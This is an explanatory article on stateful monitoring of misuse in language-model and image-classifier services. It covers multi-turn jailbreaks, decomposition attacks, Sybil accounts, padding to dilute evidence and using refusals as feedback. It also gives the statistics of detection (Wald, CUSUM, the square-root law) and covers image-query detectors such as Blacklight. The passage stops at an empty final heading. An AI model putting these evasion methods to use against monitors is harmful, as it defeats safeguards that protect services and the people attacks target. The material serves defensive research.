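# Can stateful monitoring defend against attackers who plan entire conversations?

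## What is stateful monitoring, and what is an attacker who plans?

Stateful monitoring detects misuse of an online service by judging each request partly by the requests that came before it. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run detectors that block misuse such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Most of these detectors are stateless filters, which judge each request alone. An attacker who knows this can split a forbidden task into many requests that each look harmless. A stateful monitor keeps a history of requests so that it can judge them together.

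OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that some risks only show up across multiple conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A student might ask any one of these questions, but a person who asks all of them looks more like someone preparing a break-in.

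Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) define stateless and stateful monitoring as functions in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. A stateless filter C takes only the current request xₜ and returns C(xₜ), which is 1 for reject and 0 for allow. A stateful monitor also takes a state Sₜ₋₁, a record of earlier requests, and returns C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁). It then updates the record by a rule U that the defender chooses, Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ), starting from an empty S₀. The same request can therefore get different verdicts at different times or for different users, depending on the record.

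A harmless example shows why someone would want stateful monitoring. Suppose a company's internal chatbot can search its planning systems but must not reveal when a new product goes on sale. An employee asks for the launch date, and the chatbot refuses. The employee then asks in which weeks the factory is running extra shifts, when the freight bookings to the shops begin, and for which weeks the company has bought advertising slots. The chatbot answers all three questions because staff ask such things every day, and together the answers suggest a launch in the second week of October. Examining the freight question more closely would not have helped, because the logistics department asks it in the same words.

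Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* describe an auditor placed between a user and a database of private values. The auditor checks whether the answer to each new query, combined with all the answers already given, would reveal something secret, and denies the query if it would.

### The five parts of a monitor

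Monitors differ in what they store, how long they store it, which requests they group, how they compare or summarise the history, and what happens when they flag something. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed an early monitor in which all five choices are easy to see. The monitor protects an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, against people who search for a slightly altered picture that the program will mislabel.

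That monitor stores a short code for each picture instead of the picture itself. A neural network produces the codes, giving similar codes to pictures that look alike. This saves space and limits how much private material the service holds. Monitors for text often keep more. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic retains both the prompts sent to its most capable models and the outputs. Keeping outputs matters in a case like the launch date because the questions alone would show only that someone asked about freight, not what they learned.

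Chen and colleagues keep the history for a limited time or number of requests. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept the data for 30 days, then deleted it unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A patient attacker can exploit any limit by spacing requests far enough apart. If an employee waits six weeks between the freight question and the advertising question, a 30-day store will have deleted the first before the second arrives.

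The accumulation unit is the set of requests that a monitor judges together, which can be a conversation, an account, or all traffic. In the launch-date example, a monitor that works by conversation never judges the three questions together if the employee asks them in separate chats. A monitor that works by account does, unless the employee borrows a colleague's login. One that covers all traffic always does, but it also has to judge them alongside every innocent question about shifts and freight. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two resulting errors. Splitting one attack across several histories can let it pass, and merging unrelated innocent requests can make them look like an attack. Which error a service risks depends on linkability, its ability to tell that two requests come from the same party. *Benchmarking Mitigations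 Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a stable account and monitors each user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and looks for related requests across all accounts, as does *TwinGate* (2026), a monitor for traffic that the service cannot trace to users.

A service can read a whole conversation without storing anything. Anthropic's programming interface is stateless by default, and according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer's program sends the full conversation again with each new message. A filter that reads all of it is already a stateful monitor whose unit is the conversation, although Sabolić and colleagues count such filters as stateless. But the customer supplies this history, and can make up earlier replies from the model or leave out turns that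 might look suspicious.

Designs vary most in how they compare and summarise requests. Chen and colleagues measure the average distance between a new picture's code and the few nearest codes in the account's history, and flag the picture if that distance is too small. With text, a second language model can read the history, but only a limited amount at once, so the monitor has to select what to show it. The simplest choice is a rolling window of the latest requests. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat this by sending enough innocent requests to push the incriminating ones out of the window. Their alternative keeps each user's most suspicious requests, however old, so it resists this padding better. It is still weak in the launch-date case, where no question is suspicious enough to be kept. The monitor for all traffic in Brown and colleagues' 2026 paper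 clusters requests by similarity of content and calls the second model only when a request looks suspicious or its cluster has gathered enough evidence.

When the monitor flags a request, it can refuse it, or the service can cancel the account. Chen and colleagues suggest sometimes delaying the ban by a random number of requests, so that the attacker cannot tell which one led to it. The design that Sabolić and colleagues test blocks a whole cluster, so anyone who later asks something similar is also refused. Logging for human review gives the attacker no immediate signal, but it is slower and does not stop an attack in progress. Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers read flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which automated checks look across related interactions and OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity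 involved without access to the text.

### Three kinds of planned attack

An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and changes the attack accordingly. A planning attacker also chooses a whole sequence of requests in advance and revises it as replies arrive. These sequences come in three main kinds, and each leaves a different trace in a history.

One is the query-based attack, in which the attacker sends a classifier many trial inputs and uses the outputs to find one that fools it. Our employee would send hundreds of slightly different versions of the forbidden question, "when does it launch?", until one got past the filter. Against a stateless filter, each version is a new chance. In a history, the attempts form a dense cluster of near-duplicates, many of them refused, which few innocent users would produce. But innocent users of language models do send similar requests,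 so similarity alone is weaker evidence of an attack than it is with images.

In a multi-turn jailbreak, an attacker leads the model step by step to an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. The employee might start by asking how launches work in general, then ask how long before last year's launch the advertising began, and then ask the chatbot to apply the same reasoning to this year. Researchers have published several automated attacks of this kind. The trace they leave is a gradual change of subject, in which each message follows naturally from the last but the conversation ends far from where it began. This trace is contained in the messages of one conversation and their order, so a monitor doesn't need account records to find it.

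The questions about shifts, freight and advertising are a decomposition attack, which splits a forbidden task into acceptable requests and combines the answers elsewhere, in this case in the employee's head. The questions are not near-duplicates, and their order doesn't matter. The only sign of the attack is that the three answers together reveal a date. The attacker can also send each question from a different Sybil account (one of several accounts that one party secretly runs), at the cost of opening the accounts. Each account's history then contains a single ordinary question. Even a monitor that reads all the traffic cannot tell from the questions whether one person will combine the answers or three clerks each need one for their work.

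A monitor suited to one of these traces may be useless against another. Chen and colleagues' distance test would quickly catch hundreds of rewordings, but it would not flag a question about factory shifts followed by one about advertising.

### Measuring success and cost

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. It means little unless we know whether the cases are requests, conversations or users. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests. If each request independently had that chance of being flagged, a customer who sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one flag, and a service that banned accounts at the first flag would lose most of its busiest customers.

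An overall false positive rate can also hide how often a monitor blocks the innocent users most exposed to it. For a monitor guarding the launch date, these are the logistics clerk and the advertising buyer. They send matched benign requests, which are requests from innocent users for the same help that an attacker needs as one piece of a task. Sun and colleagues measure refusals of these requests separately from refusals of ordinary background traffic, and accept a defence only if it blocks at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of background traffic. Suppose one innocent request in a hundred is a matched one, and a monitor blocks half of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is just under 1% per request, which sounds tolerable, but the logistics clerk can't rely on a chatbot that refuses half of these requests.

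Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. The two need not add up to 100%, since a monitor may flag the advertising question after the employee has worked out the date from the other two questions. In their 2026 experiments, Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught once the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, so they also report how many steps the attacker had taken by then.

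An attacker also learns from refusals. Allow/block feedback is the one bit of information an attacker gets from seeing whether the service answered or refused a request. Shmatikov's slides describe the same problem in databases, where a denial can itself leak information. Suppose the chatbot refuses questions about events in any span of weeks that includes the launch, and answers the rest. An employee can find the launch week out of 52 in six questions by asking about half the year, then half of the remaining weeks, and so on. The employee only needs to see whether the chatbot refuses each question. In a query-based attack, the attacker uses the same bit to decide which rewordings to keep.

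### Why recorded attacks say little

Testing a detector on a collection of known attacks is easy, but those attacks predate the defence and were not written to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences for language models, using attacks tuned to each defence and large computing budgets. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap, with defences that did best on a fixed benchmark letting through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

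Recordings are probably an even poorer test of a stateful monitor. The fourth message in a recorded conversation is the same whether or not the monitor refused the third, whereas an attacker who plans would reword the request, wait a week or change accounts after a refusal. Sabolić and colleagues found that adding a stateful monitor to a stateless filter cut the success rates of two existing query-based attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. But when they adapted the attacks to the monitor, success rates reached as much as 100%.

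Their experiment also shows that defences can be hard to compare when they block innocent requests at different rates. The stateful defence blocked 3.5% of innocent requests even when nobody was attacking it, and the stateless filter blocked 0.35%. Any detector can stop more attacks by refusing more, but some stop many more attacks than others for the same increase in refusals. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), one simple defence lowered attack success by 11.7 percentage points for every point of extra refusals on safe prompts, and a more elaborate one lowered it by only 2.9. If a monitor refuses ten times as many innocent requests and also stops more attacks, some of the improvement may come from the extra refusals rather than from its memory.

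Brown and colleagues remove that doubt in their 2026 comparison by setting every detector to refuse something in 1.47% of innocent conversations. At that rate, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and the best stateless one caught 55%. But the attackers had set out to evade monitors that read one transcript at a time, and they did not change their approach against the stateful monitor, which reads many. Finding out whether stateful monitoring can defend against attackers who plan requires a harder test. The stateful and stateless detectors must refuse innocent users equally often, including those who need the same help as the attacker, and each must face an attacker who knows how it works, sees what it refuses, and plans again.

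## How much can memory add to detection, in principle?

Memory should help most when every message an attacker sends looks slightly suspicious but none looks suspicious enough to block. In the 1940s, statisticians worked out how to combine such weak evidence for quality control in factories. Their theory shows how much a stateful monitor can gain under ideal conditions, and how an attacker who plans ahead can remove most of that gain.

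### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a detector gives each message a suspicion score x. Innocent users' scores follow a probability density f₀, and attackers' scores follow another, f₁. The likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how much more probable a score is if an attacker sent the message than if an innocent user did. When messages are independent, the ratios for a whole history multiply, so their logarithms add:

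λₙ = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ, where Zₜ = log [f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)]

A single Z is weak evidence. Z averages above zero for attackers and below zero for innocent users, so the gap between their average totals after n messages grows in proportion to n. The noise partly cancels across messages, so its typical size in the total grows only with √n. With four times as many messages, the gap is four times as wide and the noise only twice as large.

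Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described a plan in which an investigator chooses the acceptable risk of each kind of mistake, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. His sequential probability ratio test compares λₙ, a measure of the evidence after n messages, with a lower threshold a₀ and an upper threshold a₁. The tester decides "innocent" if λₙ falls to a₀, decides "attacker" if it rises to a₁, and otherwise waits for the next message. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true, provided the observations are independent and identically distributed (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

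A final verdict of "innocent" is a weakness in an online service, because an attacker could behave well until the test cleared the account. Simply letting the total run on has a similar flaw. Hundreds of innocent messages would push it so far below zero that a later attack might finish before the total recovered. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, published in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

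Λₙ = max(0, Λₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), starting from Λ₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when Λₙ reaches a threshold. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the delay between the start of an attack and the alarm as approximately log γ / D, where γ is the average number of innocent messages between false alarms and D is the average Z of an attacker's message. No other rule with equally rare false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

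### A conversation of fifty messages

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and a mean of 0 for innocent users and 0.5 for attackers. The two distributions overlap so much that a single score is nearly useless. Each conversation has 50 messages with independent scores, and the service will accept flagging 1% of innocent conversations.

A filter without memory can flag a conversation only when one message scores very high. To leave 99% of innocent 50-message conversations unflagged, it must pass each innocent message with probability 0.99^(1/50) = 0.9998, which puts the threshold at 3.54. An attacker's message exceeds that threshold with probability 0.0012, so the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − (1 − 0.0012)⁵⁰, or about 6%.

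A monitor with memory can add the scores. In this example Z = 0.5x − 0.125, so for conversations of equal length, adding the scores works as well as adding the Zs. An innocent user's total has mean 0 and standard deviation √50 = 7.07, so the threshold that flags 1% of innocent users is 2.326 × 7.07 = 16.4. An attacker's total has mean 50 × 0.5 = 25 and the same standard deviation. The threshold is 1.21 standard deviations below that mean, so the monitor catches about 89% of attackers.

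Wald's test reaches the same error rates sooner. Its thresholds are approximately log(0.89/0.01) = 4.49 and log(0.11/0.99) = −2.20. Dividing the average final total by the average step of 0.125 gives about 30 messages for an attacker and 17 for an innocent user, if we ignore the small overshoot at the thresholds.

Now suppose the attacker plans the conversation, and only 10 of the 50 messages need to carry the signal. The other 40 are ordinary questions about recipes or spreadsheets. The attacker's average total falls to 10 × 0.5 = 5, but the noise and the threshold don't change. The threshold is now (16.4 − 5)/7.07 = 1.62 standard deviations above the attacker's mean, so the monitor catches the attacker about 5% of the time. Padding therefore works even against a monitor that counts every message, not just those in a rolling window.

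The loss comes from not knowing which messages are suspicious. A monitor that could pick out the ten suspicious messages and add up only their scores would face noise of √10 = 3.16 instead of 7.07, and would catch about 23%. Page's rule does not solve this problem. When tuned to a shift of 0.5, it adds 0.125 on average to its total for each suspicious message and subtracts 0.125 for each ordinary one, so the total drifts back towards zero whenever fewer than half the messages are suspicious.

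Alternatively, the attacker can send all 50 suspicious messages but spread them evenly over ten accounts that the service cannot link. Each account's total then has mean 2.5 and standard deviation √5 = 2.24, and the threshold for flagging 1% of innocent accounts is 2.326 × 2.24 = 5.2. The attacker's mean is 1.21 standard deviations below that threshold, so the monitor flags each account about 11% of the time. It has a roughly 70% chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰) of flagging at least one of the ten. But if the service only closes the accounts it flags, the attacker loses about one account in ten and finishes most of the work.

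The same method gives the figures for a filter without memory:

| What the attacker does | Flag any single high score | Flag a high sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 suspicious messages, one account | 6% | 89% |
| 10 suspicious and 40 ordinary messages, one account | 2% | 5% |
| 50 suspicious messages over ten accounts | 4% of accounts | 11% of accounts |

Memory still helps in every row, but planning removes most of its advantage. None of the attacker's messages has become any harder to recognise.

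### The square-root law

If k of n messages are suspicious, the attacker's total stands out from the noise by 0.5k/√n standard deviations. An attacker willing to accept a 5% chance of being caught can therefore send 10 suspicious messages among 50, 20 among 200, or 100 among 5,000. The number of suspicious messages the attacker can send grows only with the square root of the history's length.

The same relationship limits steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files such as photographs. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves a simple version for a picture of n independent pixels, each either 0 or 1. Hiding a message changes the probability of a 1 in m of them. If m grows faster than √n, someone can detect the message as reliably as they like by counting the 1s, given a large enough picture. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector approaches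 random guessing as the picture grows. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three real hiding methods and found that detector performance followed the law.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, prove a similar law for radio. Alice sends Bob a faint signal while a warden, Willie, tries to distinguish it from noise. Let α be Willie's probability of a false alarm and β his probability of missing a transmission. Pure guessing gives α + β = 1, and Alice wants to keep him close to that. After n readings, even his best test satisfies

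α + β ≥ 1 − √(nD/2)

where D measures how much Alice's signal changes the distribution of a single reading. For a weak signal of power P in noise of power σ², D is about P²/(4σ⁴). Because the power enters as a square, halving it leaves Willie with only a quarter of the evidence per reading. Alice can hold nD constant by reducing her power in proportion to 1/√n. Her total power over all n readings then grows with √n, and so does the number of bits that Bob can recover. If she tries to send more than this, either Willie can detect her almost without error or Bob cannot read the message reliably.

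Bash and colleagues also let Alice transmit at a fixed strength in a few randomly chosen time slots and stay silent in the rest, which is very close to what the attacker does by padding a conversation with recipes. The same limit applies to Alice's average power.

The law protects a service only partly. An attacker who keeps misusing one account must make the misuse an ever smaller share of its traffic to stay hidden. But many attackers have a task of fixed size, which they can hide with enough filler. In our example, an attacker who accepts a 5% chance of being caught needs a history of 1,250 messages to send 50 suspicious ones, and 5,000 to send 100 at the same risk. Writing that much filler by hand may deter a person, but a program can write it instead.

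The square root also applies only to messages that the monitor judges together. At the 5% risk, one account with 500 messages can carry about 32 suspicious ones, while ten accounts with 50 messages each can carry 100 in total. Ker discusses the equivalent problem of a hidden message spread over many files. If the detector pools evidence from all the files, a square-root law again limits the total, although in 2010 he knew of no good way to pool it. A service can pool evidence from the ten accounts only if it can link them.

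### Where real conversations break the assumptions

The law assumes that the attacker imitates normal traffic imperfectly. If the imitation is perfect, no test can detect it, and the amount that can be hidden grows in proportion to the length. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, considered perfect imitation unlikely for digital media because neither side knows the statistics of real photographs perfectly. It is much easier in conversation. In the launch-date example, the freight question reads the same whoever asks it, so f₁ and f₀ are equal for that message and Z is zero. The total stays at zero however many such messages are added.

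A monitor can only catch such an attack by scoring combinations of messages. It must estimate how much more probable the freight question is from an attacker than from an innocent user, given the earlier questions, rather than how suspicious the freight question is by itself. In the formula, each density in Zₜ becomes conditional on the earlier messages. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe Tze Leung Lai's 1981 result that Wald's test stays close to optimal for dependent observations, as long as the average evidence per observation settles towards a constant. Estimating the conditional probabilities is harder, because a defender would need to know how often innocent people ask about shifts, freight and advertising together.

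The square-root limit also assumes that the watcher knows what normal looks like. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) notes that the limit no longer applies when the watcher is unsure of the noise level, and the sender can then send at a constant rate. A service has this problem because its innocent users differ from one another. A security researcher's messages may all look somewhat suspicious, while a pastry chef's may not.

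Even small habits of this kind make detection much harder. Suppose any two scores from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of a 50-message total rises from 50 to 50 × (1 + 49 × 0.1) = 295, and its standard deviation from 7.1 to 17.2. With the old threshold of 16.4, the monitor flags 17% of innocent conversations instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to 40 restores the 1%, but recall falls from 89% to 19%. At that rate of false alarms, recall never rises above 23% however many messages the monitor reads, because extra messages only help it measure more precisely what kind of user this is, and some innocent users are of the same kind. A monitor could instead compare users with their own past behaviour, but this doesn't work for new accounts.

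Other differences also favour the attacker. Alice and Bob usually need to share a secret that lets Bob, but not Willie, find the signal. Ker reports that in steganography this secret must grow at least in proportion to the message. An attacker using a chatbot needs no such secret, because the same person hides the questions and reads the answers. Willie only listens, whereas a service that refuses requests also shows the attacker which ones it allows and which it blocks.

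*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the square-root law is not universal, since in some models of steganography the amount of hidden information can grow in direct proportion to the length of the communication. Conversations probably lie between the two cases. Requests that reveal something about their purpose should roughly follow the square-root law, but requests that innocent users also make in the same words need not.

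### Why rare attackers make false alarms matter

Flagging 1% of innocent conversations sounds strict until we count the conversations. By Bayes' theorem, if a share π of cases are attacks, the share of alarms that are genuine is

π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on the false positive rate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector with perfect recall can flag no more than about one innocent record in 100,000. If it flags one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are genuine. Axelsson cites research on power station and factory operators suggesting that people largely stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings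 are false.

Suppose a chatbot service has 10 million users, each of whom has one 50-message conversation a week, and 100 of them are attackers who do not pad or split their messages. The monitor that adds scores catches 89 of the attackers and flags about 100,000 innocent users, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 is genuine. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, a week's alarms take over 8,000 hours to review, which is full-time work for about 200 people. If the service blocks flagged users automatically instead, it interrupts about 100,000 innocent users every week.

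To cut false alarms to 100 a week, the service must flag only one innocent conversation in 100,000. At that rate, the filter without memory catches roughly one attacker in 8,000, and the monitor that adds scores catches 23%. With histories of 120 messages instead of 50, the monitor would again catch 89%. The best theoretical argument for memory is that, if the evidence really is independent, 2.4 times as much history makes false alarms a thousand times rarer without lowering recall. A comparison at a 1% false positive rate therefore understates the advantage of memory at the rates a large service needs.

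*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly uses time, proposing policies that wait instead of acting on every alarm. But the strict threshold also makes padding more effective. When 10 of 50 messages are suspicious, the monitor's recall at one false alarm in 100,000 is about 0.02%.

### What the calculations take for granted

All these figures depend on the monitor grouping messages correctly. Dividing an attacker's messages among ten accounts lowered the detection rate to 11% per account, and merging them with other people's messages can be worse. If the monitor pools the 50 suspicious messages with 4,950 innocent ones, the attacker's messages raise the total score by 25, but the noise in that total is √5,000 ≈ 71. The monitor then flags the pool 2.4% of the time, barely more often than an innocent pool. A monitor that covers all traffic therefore has to work out which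 messages belong together before it can usefully add up their scores.

The calculations also assume that the defender knows how attackers' scores differ from everyone else's. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) surveys statistical methods for cases where this is unknown. Some estimate the difference from the data as it arrives. Others don't use a likelihood ratio, but they respond more slowly to the weak changes that a careful attacker produces.

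An adaptive attacker can also study the monitor and then reduce the difference. If rewording the messages lowers their average score from 0.5 to 0.25, a monitor that sums the scores over 50 messages catches 29% of attackers instead of 89%. The defender is in a stronger position when an attack can hardly work without leaving a particular trace, such as the near-duplicate images that a query-based attack submits to an image classifier.

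## How do image classifiers detect an attack from its queries?

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. If an attacker changes each pixel in a photograph of a dog by at most 5% of the brightness range, in the right direction, a classifier may label it a truck. Anyone with a copy of the classifier can calculate the right changes, but an attacker who can only send pictures to an online service has to find them by trial and error, sending pictures that look very much alike.

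### Why the attacker's pictures look alike

Let F(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label for a picture x. The attacker wants the gradient of F, which is how much F would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. The model's owner can compute this from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An attacker without the weights could estimate it by changing one value at a time and measuring the change in F. But a 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so at two queries per value, a single estimate would take about 300,000 queries.

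Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a cheaper method called natural evolution strategies (NES), which changes all the values at once:

g = (1/2nσ) × Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n

Each uᵢ is a picture of random noise, and the small number σ sets its strength. If adding the noise gives a higher F than subtracting it, the estimate g moves towards uᵢ, and otherwise it moves away. After 2n queries, the attacker changes every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction g indicates, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and starts again from the new picture. Researchers still use the method as a test, and *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it to eight systems that recognise copies of known pictures.

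Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries to attack a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the classifier returned all its probabilities. They needed 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only the label.

The last case takes so many queries because the attacker cannot measure F. The attack starts from a picture that already has the wanted label and gradually moves it towards the original. To judge how secure the label is at each point, the attacker sends slightly noisy copies and counts how many keep the label. With the default settings that Chen and colleagues describe, one gradient estimate uses 50 copies at each of four points, so the attacker sends 200 nearly identical pictures before moving the picture one step.

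Other attacks look for the decision boundary, the border between pictures that get one label and pictures that get another. The attacker tests the picture halfway between the original and one with the wanted label, then keeps testing the midpoint of whichever half contains the boundary. After ten tests, the gap is about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then takes small steps along the boundary towards the original.

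Attackers find it hard to avoid small steps, because querying a picture far from the current one reveals little about which way to move next. In the attacks tested in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022), consecutive pictures were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of innocent ones. An attacker can avoid leaving this trace by training a substitute classifier, attacking that, and hoping the result also fools the service. Neither the 2019 detector nor Blacklight can catch such attacks, and the developers of both suggest training the classifier on adversarial images made with other models as a separate defence.

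### Comparing pictures within an account

The 2019 detector compares each new picture with earlier ones from the same account, so it needs a measure of similarity. The distance between pixel values is too easy for an attacker to manipulate. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour pictures, each represented by 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Adding 0.05 to every number makes a picture slightly brighter and moves it a distance of 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77. The noisy copies in a label-only attack are normally about 0.032 from the picture they came from. An attacker could make near-duplicates seem almost 90 times further apart by varying the brightness.

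The detector therefore compares its stored codes, which are lists of 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder, the network that produces them, on pairs of pictures to minimise

L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

Here eᵢ and eₚ are the codes of a picture and an altered copy of it, perhaps rotated or brightened, and eⱼ and eₙ are the codes of two different pictures. The first term pulls the codes of a picture and its copy together, and the second pushes the codes of different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches m.

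The detector averages the distances to the 50 nearest codes and flags a picture if the average is below a threshold. The service then clears the account's history and cancels the account. Comparing with more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, so attackers must spread their pictures further apart. But the benefit levels off at about 50 neighbours, and the detector can't flag anything until it has stored that many pictures.

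A banned attacker can open another account and continue, so Chen and colleagues counted detections per successful attack. The Boundary attack, which follows the decision boundary, took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. The label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures, but they still succeeded every time. The defence therefore deters attackers only if accounts are expensive, since getting one mislabelled picture takes 288 accounts with Boundary or 6,377 with NES.

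Li and colleagues argue that Sybil accounts, the extra accounts one attacker controls, are cheap. When they let eight attacks switch accounts after each ban, all eight succeeded as often as they did with no defence, between 85% and 100% of the time. The detector caught only 1% to 2% of the queries. An attacker who knew the detection rule could avoid bans by sending 30 pictures from each account before switching to the next.

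### One table for every account

A service could instead pool the pictures from all accounts. Near-duplicates would still stand out, because their similarity links them no matter who sent them, whereas weak suspicion scores would be lost among the innocent traffic. Speed is the obstacle, because with a million stored pictures, the 2019 detector takes 12 seconds to check a new one, while the classifier labels it in 50 milliseconds.

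Blacklight searches faster because it looks for exact matches between small pieces of pictures. It first rounds each pixel value coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear:

Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / 50⌋

Each pixel value, originally between 0 and 255, becomes a whole number from 0 to 5. The salt is a secret image of random values that hides the rounding boundaries from attackers.

Blacklight then writes the rounded values in one long row and cuts it into overlapping segments of 20 values, each starting one value after the last. A 32×32 colour picture gives 3,053 segments. A one-way hash function turns each segment into a large, random-looking number. Identical segments always give the same number, but nobody can feasibly work out the segment from the number. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest numbers as the picture's fingerprint. This is like choosing 50 segments at random, except that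 the same picture always gives the same 50. Anti-spam systems had already used similar fingerprints on bulk mail.

The service checks each new fingerprint against a single table covering all users and refuses the request if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any one earlier picture. For small pictures, this takes 4 to 8 milliseconds, even with a million fingerprints in the table.

A small example shows how near-identical pictures can share hashes. Suppose a picture has eight pixels, a segment has three values, a fingerprint is the three largest hashes, and there is no salt. Picture B is picture A with each pixel changed by at most 3. The hash values are invented.

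| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 12, 60, 130, 210, 175, 30, 98, 220 | 14, 58, 131, 208, 177, 29, 101, 219 |
| Rounded | 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 0, 2, 4 |
| Segments | 012, 124, 243, 430, 301, 014 | 012, 124, 243, 430, 302, 024 |
| Hashes | 417, 903, 268, 756, 831, 122 | 417, 903, 268, 756, 95, 540 |
| Fingerprint | 903, 831, 756 | 903, 756, 540 |

Only the seventh pixel crosses a rounding boundary, from 98 to 101, which changes the last two segments. The fingerprints still share two of their three hashes, so a rule that flags a match of more than half would refuse picture B. It would refuse B even if A and B came from different accounts, so opening Sybil accounts doesn't help the attacker.

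Blacklight also never bans anyone. An innocent user whose picture happens to match loses one answer, not their account, so the service can reasonably refuse every match.

### Near-zero success

Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on four classifiers, with 500 or 1,000 attempts for each combination. Blacklight detected every attempt, usually within the first eight queries, although detecting the Boundary attack took up to 42. When the service refused each detected query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This result is most informative for CIFAR-10, where the same attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time without the defence. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one attack succeeded only 1% of the time even without the defence.

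Blacklight rarely flagged innocent requests. Its false positive rate per request was 0.37% on a million ImageNet pictures. The rate averaged the same on Flickr photographs that matched a single keyword, with a high of 1.01% for "snail". On frames from videos of celebrities, it was 1.74%. These frames are the closest equivalent here to matched benign requests, because innocent users who send them produce near-duplicates, as an attacker does.

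Li and colleagues first removed exact duplicates, about 1.3% of the Flickr photographs, which Blacklight would also have flagged. But a service could answer an exact duplicate by repeating its earlier answer, which would tell an attacker nothing new.

The Blacklight paper also adapts the defense to a classifier of film reviews and tests three attacks that reword a review until the classifier misjudges it. None succeeded, and the false positive rate was 0.49% per request. Like the image attacks, these attacks send many versions of nearly the same input.

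*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) proposed a variant that uses a perceptual hash, which is designed to give similar codes to pictures that look alike. PIHA smooths the picture, separates brightness from colour, and encodes the local texture of each block, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). Like Blacklight, it keeps one store for all users and refuses queries that match. Perceptual hashes can match too readily. When Li and colleagues tried an older one, it flagged over 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

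### Disguising the queries

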